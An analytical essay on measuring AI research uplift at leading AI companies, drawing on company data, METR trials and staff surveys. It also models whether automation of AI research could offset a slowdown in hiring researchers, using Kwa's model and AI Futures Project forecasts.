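A shortage of researchers in the early 2030s would matter less if AI systems were doing much of the research by then. AI systems already write most of the code at Anthropic, and AI *agents*, which work through a task over many steps, can complete some research tasks that would take a person hours. It is much harder to say how much this increases research output.

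### Faster coding and faster research

The quantity to measure is *research uplift*, or how much AI boosts research as a whole with compute held constant. Nobody can observe it directly, because that would require an identical group of researchers working without AI.

Many published figures cover coding instead, because code is easy to count. Faster coding leaves the rest of a researcher's work as slow as before, a limit that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If coding takes up a share c of the work and becomes k times as fast, total output rises by a factor of

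1 ÷ [(1 − c) + c ÷ k]

Suppose a project takes a researcher 40 hours, half of them spent coding. If AI makes coding four times as fast, the coding takes 5 hours instead of 20 and the whole project takes 25, so the overall uplift is 1.6x. Even if coding took no time, the uplift would be only 2x.

| Share of work that is coding | Coding 2x as fast | Coding 4x as fast | Coding 8x as fast | Coding takes no time |
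|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.3x | 1.3x |
| 50% | 1.3x | 1.6x | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| 75% | 1.6x | 2.3x | 2.9x | 4.0x |

The formula assumes that every project still needs the same amount of other work. The uplift will be higher if researchers can replace some thinking with quickly written code, for instance by testing ten ideas instead of debating which one to test, and lower if they have to spend time checking the AI's work.

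Outsiders would need to know how researchers spend their time to use the formula. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes this as a metric, along with the share of research spending that goes to capital. In a note for METR, two economists write that AI companies have recently released a lot of useful data but could release much more. The most uncertain relationship in their model is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as AI becomes more capable.

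### What the companies count

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Other software generated some of the rest, so people wrote less than 20% by hand. But a high share doesn't necessarily mean a large gain in productivity. If engineers spent as long checking Claude's code as they would have spent writing it, Claude could write all of it without saving any time.

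Output per person is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned someone to them for that long, so they were probably worth less than four years of an engineer's usual work.

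Kwa, who estimated the research uplift from this eightfold rise in code output, notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. A commenter pointed out that if coding had taken half of researchers' time, and each line of useful code always needed the same amount of other work, code output could at most have doubled. By the same logic, output could have risen eightfold only if coding had taken at least seven-eighths of their time. It seems more likely that much of the new code needs less thought per line, or matters less.

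In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where it "leads" the task, it can do most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5, where an AI system would find a problem, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*).

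Claude rated its own contribution. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. The jump from 1% to 26% may exaggerate the change, because a small improvement can move many tasks from just below a threshold to just above it.

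The index can give a rough idea of how much uplift is possible, though it does not measure uplift. Researchers would be about 2.4 times as productive if the index's percentages were shares of working time, the 26% that Claude leads took people no time, and the 64% at AL3 took half as long as before. The assumption about the 26% is too generous because supervision takes time, and the halving is a guess.

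According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by September the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

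A later update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that the success rate of agents working on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026 on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Suppose a researcher hands a six-hour task to an agent, spends half an hour on instructions and checking, and does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. With a 35% success rate, the task takes the researcher 4.4 hours on average, a productivity uplift of about 1.4x. With the March success rate of 13%, the uplift would have been only 1.05x. Real uplift is probably higher, because researchers can correct an agent partway through or use part of a failed attempt.

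The amount of work agents do is a weaker measure of uplift. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, but this does not make its researchers four times as productive. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that a person can gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day.

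### The work that remains with people

Success also depends on the kind of task. OpenAI found that agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote.

To test Claude's research judgment, Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour that set the work back. It showed various models the work up to that point, asked what they would do next, and had another copy of Claude compare their suggestions with the researcher's choice. By April 2026, Claude judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better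 only about 20% of the time.

Agents do much better when people have already defined the problem and how to score the results. Anthropic had agents study how well a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model achieved with correct answers. The agents closed 97%, though they spent 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people work in a week. The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

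Lambert thinks this difference will persist, because the best researchers make many ideas work together, whereas agents are good at improving one number at a time. Anthropic answers this kind of objection by arguing that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude now does this well. Even if Anthropic is right, the people who spend most of their time choosing research directions could still limit how fast the whole company moves.

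### What researchers think AI is worth

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4x, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, according to The Indian Express, staff who used the company's most capable internal model put their gain at about 12x, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

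Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October answers very weak evidence. Employees had answered informal Slack polls without much effort, and an individual's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and for how coarse its questions were and how it framed them.

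OpenAI asked its researchers what share of their team's headcount they would give up rather than lose the most capable coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40%. When the question was about compute instead, the median answer was 30%. The headcount answer gives an estimate of research uplift. If 60 people with agents achieve as much as 100 people without them, each person achieves about 1.7 times as much with agents.

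Together, the two answers also imply a labor share of 0.41, the value of s at which losing 30% of compute cancels a 1.7x uplift in the equation I = E^(1−s) × L^s. Salaries made up the same share of OpenAI's reported 2024 budget. This agreement may be a coincidence, since the answers are medians from separate questions about a short period. A team would let its least productive members go first, so it would lose less than 40% of its output, and the uplift would be below 1.7x. But if the researchers assumed they could fall back on older agents, the uplift compared with no AI would be higher.

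### Trials and field data

Randomized trials can measure AI's effect on productivity without relying on people's impressions of their own work. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes two trials by METR. In the first, from February to June 2025, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. METR began the second in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to decline, so the trial probably underestimates the speedup. METR also had trouble measuring the time spent on a task when a developer ran several agents at once.

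Trials of older tools found modest gains. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) reports that, in three company trials with 4,867 developers, a code-completion assistant raised the number of finished tasks by 26%. Less experienced developers gained more, which is a reason not to apply the result to researchers at leading AI companies.

The most relevant trial is a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). METR gave participants eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and randomly assigned them one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

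METR designed the pilot so that nobody had to work without AI, so it measures only the difference between two models. If Opus 4.6 also helped, the uplift from Fable 5 over no AI would be more than 1.8x. But the task suits AI unusually well, because participants can measure every improvement immediately. Anthropic uses a similar test, in which Claude speeds up code that trains a small model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup, whereas Mythos Preview averaged about 52x. Nobody thinks AI speeds up research as a whole by anything close to that factor.

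Ordinary software companies can produce more code with AI agents without finishing more work. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied more than 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026. After companies introduced AI agents, they produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more merge requests (proposals to add code to a shared codebase), but the rate at which they completed tasks and major product features did not change significantly.

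Code review seems to have become the bottleneck. Merge requests took 49% longer to be accepted on average, the share that needed changes nearly doubled, and 14% more employees took part in reviews. Anthropic has also found that human review limits how fast it can use new code, and now has Claude check every proposed change.

But these companies used AI far less than Anthropic did. Agents accounted for only 10.8% of their merge requests as of March 2026. Their experience suggests that extra code is a poor measure of uplift, but it does not show that uplift at Anthropic or OpenAI is close to zero.

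### What faster progress implies

METR's assessment of Anthropic starts from research results, measured by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x). Its overall estimate of about 2x applies to well-specified tasks, and it would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

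*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x if the comparison includes models from other companies. Anthropic's own estimates were also lower. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) cites a speedup of at least 1.5x from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released six weeks earlier, and about 1.7x from the documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer, unreleased models.

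Infobae reports further reasons for doubt. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement in real work, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees with many of METR's conclusions but finds it "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up research. But METR also thought Anthropic's August public risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

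Doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require a research uplift much larger than 2x. In the standard model, with a labor share of 0.33, a 2x uplift doubles what each researcher achieves but speeds up algorithmic progress by only 26%. Training compute keeps growing as before, so effective compute grows only about 11% faster.

The table shows that uplift for several of METR's figures. The estimates assume that AI caused 80% of each acceleration, that better algorithms previously accounted for 44% of the growth in effective compute, and that benchmark scores rise steadily with the logarithm of effective compute. They also assume that researchers do not duplicate one another's work (λ = 1).

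| Acceleration of benchmark scores | Required speedup of algorithmic progress | Research uplift, s = 0.33 | Research uplift, s = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x (lowest analysis) | 1.2x | 1.7x | 1.3x |
| 1.4x (with other companies' models) | 1.7x | 5x | 2.3x |
| 1.9x (main estimate) | 2.6x | 19x | 4.2x |
| 2.9x (highest analysis) | 4.4x | 91x | 9x |

With the lower labor share, METR's main estimate implies an uplift of 19x, more than even staff at Anthropic report. Something in the calculation is probably wrong. Labor may contribute more than a third of research input, in which case a workforce freeze would also slow progress more. The benchmarks may overstate progress. AI may also help in ways that do not count as labor, for instance by making experiments more efficient, so that researchers can run more of them on the same chips.

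### A range for coding and a range for research

A defensible estimate is that AI makes coders at the leading AI companies 2 to 8 times as productive in late 2026. The lower end comes from METR's pilot, in which a newer model gave a 1.8x speedup over an older one. The older model probably helped too, so the speedup over working without AI was probably larger. Even 2x could be too high for messier work than optimizing a script. The upper end comes from an eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic, which overstated the productivity gain at the time, though models have improved since.

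Estimates of how much AI multiplies research labor as a whole range from about 1.3x to 5x. If coding takes half of researchers' time and becomes twice as fast, the uplift is 1.3x. The upper end comes from METR's estimates of how much progress has sped up, which imply an uplift of about 4x to 5x if either the labor share is high or the acceleration was only 1.4x. To reach nearly 5x under Amdahl's law, AI would have to make 90% of all research work eight times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with how often OpenAI's agents still fail.

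An uplift of around 2x fits most of the evidence, including the 1.7x implied by OpenAI's survey and the 2.4x from the rough calculation with Anthropic's index. Both estimates depend on the companies' own data, and no trial has yet compared research at a leading AI company with and without current AI systems. Making up for a workforce freeze would also require uplift to keep growing, and even a correct figure for 2026 would give only the level for that year.

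## How much automation would replace the missing researchers?

Under mid-range assumptions, AI would have to automate about two-thirds of AI research tasks to replace the growth lost in a sharp hiring slowdown. Less favorable assumptions raise the figure to 98% or make replacement impossible. The result depends mostly on how quickly automation spreads, because the human workforce would have kept growing and AI labor would have to do the same to replace it.

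### One-time gains and continuing growth

A 2x uplift does as much for research as doubling the workforce once. If the workforce had been doubling every year, a 2x uplift would make up for one year without growth, and uplift would have to double again for each year after that. If the workforce had been growing 1.6x a year, a 2x uplift would make up for nearly 18 months without growth.

These figures treat uplift as extra people. In his July 2026 analysis for METR of Anthropic's code output, Thomas Kwa distinguishes this *parallel* uplift from *serial* uplift, in which the same people work faster. Doubling researchers' speed is worth more than doubling their number, because someone working twice as fast doesn't have to coordinate with a second person or risk repeating their work. In the AI Futures Project's model, serial uplift is the square root of parallel uplift, so doubling everyone's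 speed is worth as much as quadrupling their number. A 2x speedup would then make up for two missing years of doubling the workforce rather than one.

Kwa's data also allow a rough estimate of how fast uplift has grown. Anthropic's code output per contributor was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. In the simplest version of his calculation, where coding is half of research, uplift is the square root of these numbers, or 1.6x, 2.4x and 2.8x. Uplift therefore grew at an annualized rate of 3.2x over the whole period and 1.9x between the last two quarters. The slower rate is close to what a workforce doubling every year would have supplied.

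Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, thinks the eightfold rise may represent only about 2.5 times as much useful code, because AI writes longer code and some of it has little value. If the same discount applies in every quarter, it lowers the estimated uplift but doesn't change the growth rate. Kwa doubts that code became much wordier over the period, since AI already wrote most of it at the start. Researchers may also have produced more and more code they barely needed, which is harder to rule out. At METR, for example, people have redone a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

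Three quarters at one company are too few to establish a trend. In a later assessment of Anthropic, METR warned that its estimate of the acceleration could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up development further, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

### Kwa's model of automation

In February 2026, Kwa published a model for METR that forecasts when AI will automate AI research. It is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters. Its two equations, in the notation used so far, are:

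dA/dt = [L ÷ (1−f)]^(λ×s) × C^(λ×(1−s)) × A^(1−β)

f = 1 ÷ [1 + (H ÷ (A×C))^v]

The first is the standard model of idea production with L replaced by L ÷ (1−f), where f is the *automated share*, the fraction of research tasks that AI does without delaying the rest. C is all compute, because Kwa does not separate compute for experiments from compute for training.

Suppose 100 researchers divide their time evenly among ten equally important tasks, with 10 people on each. If AI takes over five of the tasks, the researchers can put 20 people on each of the other five. They then do as much as 200 researchers could without AI, so the uplift is 2x. If AI takes over 90% of the tasks, the uplift is 10x, and at 99% it is 100x. To match a workforce that doubled every year, AI would have to halve the share of tasks left to people every year.

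The second equation determines how f rises with effective compute (A×C). H is the amount of effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks, and v is the speed of automation. The curve is logistic, meaning it is S-shaped, and it approaches 100% but never reaches it. Kwa chose it because it is simple and because it seems natural that, once AI does more than half of the work, each further gain in capability would automate a constant fraction of what remains.

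| Parameter | Kwa's range | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency in January 2026 | 5x a year | Effective compute grows 13x a year |
| Automated share (f) in January 2026 | 0.25–0.5 | An uplift of 1.33x to 2x |
| 1/v | 1.5–4.2 | Raising f from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute |
| Labor share (s) | 0.12–0.35 | Compute contributes most of research input |
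| Duplication (λ) | 0.8–1 | Researchers rarely repeat one another's work |
| Difficulty of new ideas (β) | 0.3–1 | Each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 19% to 50% |

Kwa ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. He assumed that hiring and compute growth would slow starting in 2029. In the median run, AI automates 99% of AI research in 2032. Most runs produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035.

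Kwa assumes that time horizons do not grow faster than exponentially, that AI never automates all research, and that extra work on automated tasks cannot compensate for a shortage of people on the remaining tasks. He calls these three assumptions deliberately conservative. He also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing what to research.

Other assumptions are more generous. One is that researchers can move freely to whatever work AI cannot do, although a programmer may be poor at designing experiments. Another is that running AI researchers takes no compute away from experiments. That looks increasingly unrealistic, since Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In Kwa's faster runs, human and AI coders together have much less compute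 per worker in 2030 than they do today.

The date is most sensitive to β and v. If β is 0.9, the median moves to 2034. Kwa thinks automation would arrive after 2036 only if ideas quickly got harder to find and automation spread slowly. When a commenter added further bottlenecks to the model, the date moved back by perhaps two years. In that version, the shape of the automation curve and the growth of compute made a large difference.

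Kwa built the model in about 15 hours. He says that he doesn't put much weight on the exact date and that his overall view is more uncertain than the model's results. The model is more useful here for showing how automation and hiring combine.

### Why the labor share barely moves the date

Kwa found that varying the labor share from 0.12 to 0.35 barely changed the date when automation reaches 99%, even though a higher share should make both hiring and automation more important. He explains that labor and compute both grow quickly in the model, so their relative weights make little difference.

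With his middle values, for example, hiring and automation together make research labor grow at a rate of 1.03 in January 2026, while compute grows at 0.96. The average of the two rates, weighted by each input's share, is 0.96 if labor's share is 0.12 and 0.98 if it is 0.35.

The two labor shares give similar results only because of automation. Suppose hiring has slowed to 10% a year, compute grows 2x, algorithms still improve 5x, and AI does 90% of research tasks. Research input then grows at 0.71 with the lower labor share and 0.74 with the higher one. Without the growth in labor from automation, the rates would be 0.62 and 0.48. Kwa's result therefore means that in most of his runs, automation spreads fast enough to compensate for slower hiring, not that a workforce freeze would be harmless whatever the labor share.

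### The break-even point

Automation makes up for slower hiring when it adds as much to the growth of research labor as hiring has stopped adding. Since research labor is L ÷ (1−f), its growth rate is

g_L + (df/dt) ÷ (1−f)

On Kwa's logistic curve, the automated share rises at

df/dt = v × f × (1−f) × g_AC

where g_AC is the growth rate of effective compute. Putting this into the first expression cancels the factor (1−f), so research labor grows at

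g_L + v × f × g_AC

Automation adds little at first, because f is small. As AI takes over more tasks, its contribution rises towards a maximum of v × g_AC.

A workforce that doubles every year grows at a rate of 0.69, and one that grows 10% a year grows at 0.10. Kwa's assumed slowdown therefore removes 0.60 from the growth of research labor. Automation replaces all of it when

f = 0.60 ÷ (v × g_AC)

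The three cases in the next table apply this formula to the ends and middle of Kwa's ranges. Kwa did not publish the formula or the cases. All three assume growth stays at its January 2026 rates, with algorithms improving 5x a year and compute growing 2.6x a year, so g_AC is 2.56.

| | Fast automation | Middle values | Slow automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/v | 1.5 | 2.85 | 4.2 |
| Automated share in January 2026 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
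| Automated share at break-even | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Uplift at break-even | 1.5x | 3.0x | 47x |
| Date of break-even | Before 2026 | Spring 2027 | Early 2034 |

With middle values, automation could replace the missing researchers almost two years before hiring slows in Kwa's model, and about five years before AI does 99% of research. If algorithmic progress followed the model's own equations instead of staying at 5x a year, it would slow to a little over 4x a year by mid-2027, with middle values for the other parameters. Break-even would then come a little later, in August 2027, at an automated share of 0.71.

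Even past break-even, research labor could grow more slowly than it did just before the hiring slowdown. In the middle case, AI does 90% of research tasks at the start of 2029 and adds 0.81 to the growth rate of research labor. With the workforce doubling, the total rate is 1.50, and it falls to 0.90 when hiring slows. That is still higher than the rate from a doubling workforce without automation, so progress could continue at its historical pace, but part of the recent acceleration would disappear.

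In the slow case, falling short of break-even would slow algorithmic progress only slightly. At the start of 2029, automation would replace about 69% of the missing growth in labor, leaving a gap of 0.19. With a labor share of a third and returns to research of 0.95, a lasting gap of that size would reduce algorithmic progress from 5x a year to about 4.7x.

### Slower growth in compute

In the slow case, break-even would become impossible if the growth of effective compute fell only slightly, from its starting rate of 13x a year to below 12.3x, because automation can never add more than v × g_AC. The minimum growth rate for break-even is 5.5x a year in the middle case and 2.5x in the fast case.

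The next table shows the automated share needed to break even when one or two assumptions change at a time. "Never" means that even nearly complete automation would not replace all the missing growth. The first five rows keep Kwa's hiring slowdown, from doubling every year to 10% growth.

| Assumptions | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 5x a year, compute 2.6x | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
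| Algorithms 5x, compute 2x | 0.39 | 0.74 | Never |
| Algorithms 5x, compute 1.5x | 0.45 | 0.85 | Never |
| Algorithms 3x, compute 2.6x | 0.44 | 0.83 | Never |
| Algorithms 3x, compute 1.5x | 0.60 | Never | Never |
| First row, but a doubling workforce stops growing completely | 0.41 | 0.77 | Never |
| First row, but a workforce growing 1.6x a year stops completely | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.77 |

In the middle case, slower compute growth from 2029 would not reverse break-even if algorithms kept improving 5x a year. The automated share would already be about 0.90, and break-even requires only 0.85 when compute grows 1.5x a year. If algorithms had improved only 3x a year from the start, break-even would come in late 2028, just before the assumed slowdown in hiring. If compute growth then fell to 1.5x a year, automation could replace at most 88% of the missing growth in labor.

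The rows with slower algorithmic progress may be too pessimistic, because v and g_AC affect the result only through their product, which determines how fast the odds of automation, f ÷ (1−f), rise each year. If algorithms turned out to have improved only 3x a year while AI took over tasks at the observed pace, v would have to be higher than Kwa assumed, and break-even would come at the same time as before. Break-even is possible only if the odds rise more than 1.8-fold a year. They rise 5.5-fold in the fast case, 2.5-fold in the middle one and just over 1.8-fold in the slow one.

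Kwa has suggested a rough check of this pace. If AI did at most 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, the odds rose from at most 0.25 to 0.6. That is at least a 2.4-fold increase, close to the middle case. Both shares are guesses, though. Measuring how many tasks AI takes over each year would improve the estimate, but it wouldn't settle the dispute over how fast algorithms improve.

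### Tasks that resist automation

Kwa calls the assumption that AI never automates all research conservative, but under the logistic curve the share of research left to people can still shrink towards zero. If 10% of tasks permanently required people, uplift could never exceed 10x. That would replace nearly four years of the growth lost in Kwa's hiring slowdown, but AI could not replace any further lost growth.

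Even a few such tasks would make a large difference. If automation in the middle case follows the same curve but levels off at 90% of all tasks, its contribution to labor growth peaks at 0.47, below the 0.60 needed to break even. If it levels off at 98%, automation contributes enough to replace the missing growth from mid-2027 until late 2029, when it falls behind again, less than a year after hiring slows. A burst of automation before hiring slows would produce better algorithms, but it could not sustain the growth of research labor afterwards.

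Some evidence suggests that AI quickly runs out of easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study that compared how well AI agents and people could speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% speedup. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. The study followed a single run on one task, and newer agents might do better, but it suggests that adding AI labor may be a poor substitute for adding people.

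Bottlenecks can also arise within the algorithms. If training depends on two processes that each use half of the compute, eliminating the compute used by one only doubles efficiency. Further gains have to come from the other process, and if AI cannot improve it, people will have to. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI's uneven abilities to produce "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up progress until the part it cannot improve becomes the constraint.

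### Self-sustaining acceleration

Replacing the missing researchers requires much less of AI than *self-sustaining acceleration*, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the point at which AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in human labor, training compute or other outside inputs. At break-even, compute is still growing, and AI only has to keep research labor growing as it did before.

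In Kwa's model, if the workforce and compute both stop growing, algorithmic progress accelerates only when λ × s × v × f is greater than β. Within his ranges, that product is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so self-sustaining acceleration never happens, even though break-even comes in 2027 with middle values and earlier with fast automation. This result follows from his conservative assumptions, so it is weak evidence about whether acceleration could happen in reality.

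Researchers disagree about how much uplift it would take to double the overall pace of progress, which is a separate target from breaking even. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about 5 times as fast, and estimates that the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8 times. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40x if the observed figure was 4x. Redwood Research thinks an uplift that large would speed up progress much more than twofold. Breaking even in the middle case would take much less uplift than any of these figures, equivalent to having 3x as many people, or to working about 1.7x as fast if serial uplift is the square root of parallel uplift.

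According to Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration can sustain itself only if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. When it does, each improvement in algorithms leads to a larger one, even though ideas are getting harder to find.

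They estimate the first quantity at 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both grown about 3x a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). A model that scores one point higher must therefore raise research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

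The evidence suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. If the earlier model did not raise productivity and the 4x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 were accurate, productivity would have risen about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

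Even 9% per point is probably too high. Staff likely overestimated their gain, and it applied only to their own work, while research effort also depends on compute. If labor's share is a third, a 4x uplift raises research effort about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. But these figures average over more than a year, so the current rate could be higher, and each new model may add more than the last.

The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithms improve 10x a year, as Ho guesses, instead of 3x, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% per point. The 9% estimate would exceed it, but the 3% estimate would not. In a note for METR, two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

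## Do forecasts put research automation before the slowdown?

In most recent forecasts that model AI research, AI takes over coding at the leading companies between 2027 and the early 2030s. Forecasters expect growth in the number of researchers to slow between 2029 and the early 2030s, so coding automation would probably come first or at about the same time. They disagree much more about when AI could do the rest of research. Several well-known forecasts that date automation leave out the number of researchers, so they don't predict when a shortage of people would begin.

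### How researchers enter the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model from December 2025 simulates progress at a leading AI company. Its inputs include projections of the company's compute and human workforce, and growth in both slows over time. The simulation then repeats a cycle:

1. Human programmers and AI agents together supply coding labor. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the coding tasks.
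2. Coding labor and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company can run.
3. The company's *research taste*, its skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and learning from experiments, determines how much it gains from each one.
4. These gains make algorithms more efficient, though each improvement makes the next one harder. Better algorithms and more training compute then produce AI systems that are better at coding and have better taste.

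The number of people matters only in the first step. Research taste is an average across the company's researchers, so doubling their number with equally good hires leaves it unchanged. In this model, a workforce freeze therefore causes a shortage of programmers, the people AI is closest to replacing. If a company that runs more experiments also needs more people to choose and interpret them, the model understates the harm from a freeze.

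The model's *Automated Coder* milestone is an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. Its *Superhuman AI Researcher* milestone is an AI that also has the research taste of the best human researcher. AI could make up for slower hiring before either milestone, but only the second would make all human researchers obsolete.

The group's previous model, which accompanied the April 2025 scenario of rapid automation *AI 2027*, would have shown no harm from a freeze. It implicitly assumed that algorithms do not get harder to improve. Correcting this assumption and lowering the estimate of how much AI helps before coding is fully automated delayed the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder by about two years.

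### How the dates have moved

In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. With his parameters, the model's median was late 2030. He chose a later date because the model might contain mistakes, as its predecessor had, and because a shortage of data could slow progress.

In Lifland's forecast, more than fifty years separate the median from the 90th percentile. The AI Futures Project attributes this gap partly to compute and human labor growing more slowly later in the forecast. Any given amount of progress then takes longer, so uncertainty about how much progress automation requires spreads over more years.

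For example, in December Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of about 3 years at 80% reliability, while Lifland thought it would need about 125 years. These figures differ by a little over five doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI would meet Lifland's requirement 22 months after Kokotajlo's. But if compute growth had slowed to 1.5x a year and hiring had stopped, the earlier estimates imply that effective compute would grow about a third as fast as before. If horizon growth slowed in proportion, the gap would be more than five years.

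In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought the time horizon was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his time horizon requirement from 3 years to 1 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The forecast depends even more on whether the doubling time stays constant. Kokotajlo expects each doubling of the horizon to come sooner than the last, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an unlimited horizon. When he assumed a constant doubling time and kept his other December parameters, his forecast for the Automated Coder was five years later, in 2034. That assumption alone could move coding automation from before the hiring slowdown to after it. With a constant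 doubling time of about four months, the more recent rate, the forecast was 2030.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

In its August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group relies less on time horizons. It prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, assuming that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2x, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x. On these estimates, the excess grows from 1 to 19 in 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028, counting from August 2026.

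The next table varies the two starting estimates and keeps the 20x threshold. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly the lowest plausible uplift today, while 4x is the average from an Anthropic staff survey. The shortest doubling time comes from Anthropic's surveys, adjusted for an unusually strong model, and the longest is a deliberately pessimistic assumption.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Excess doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
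|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Spring 2029 | Spring 2030 | Early 2034 |
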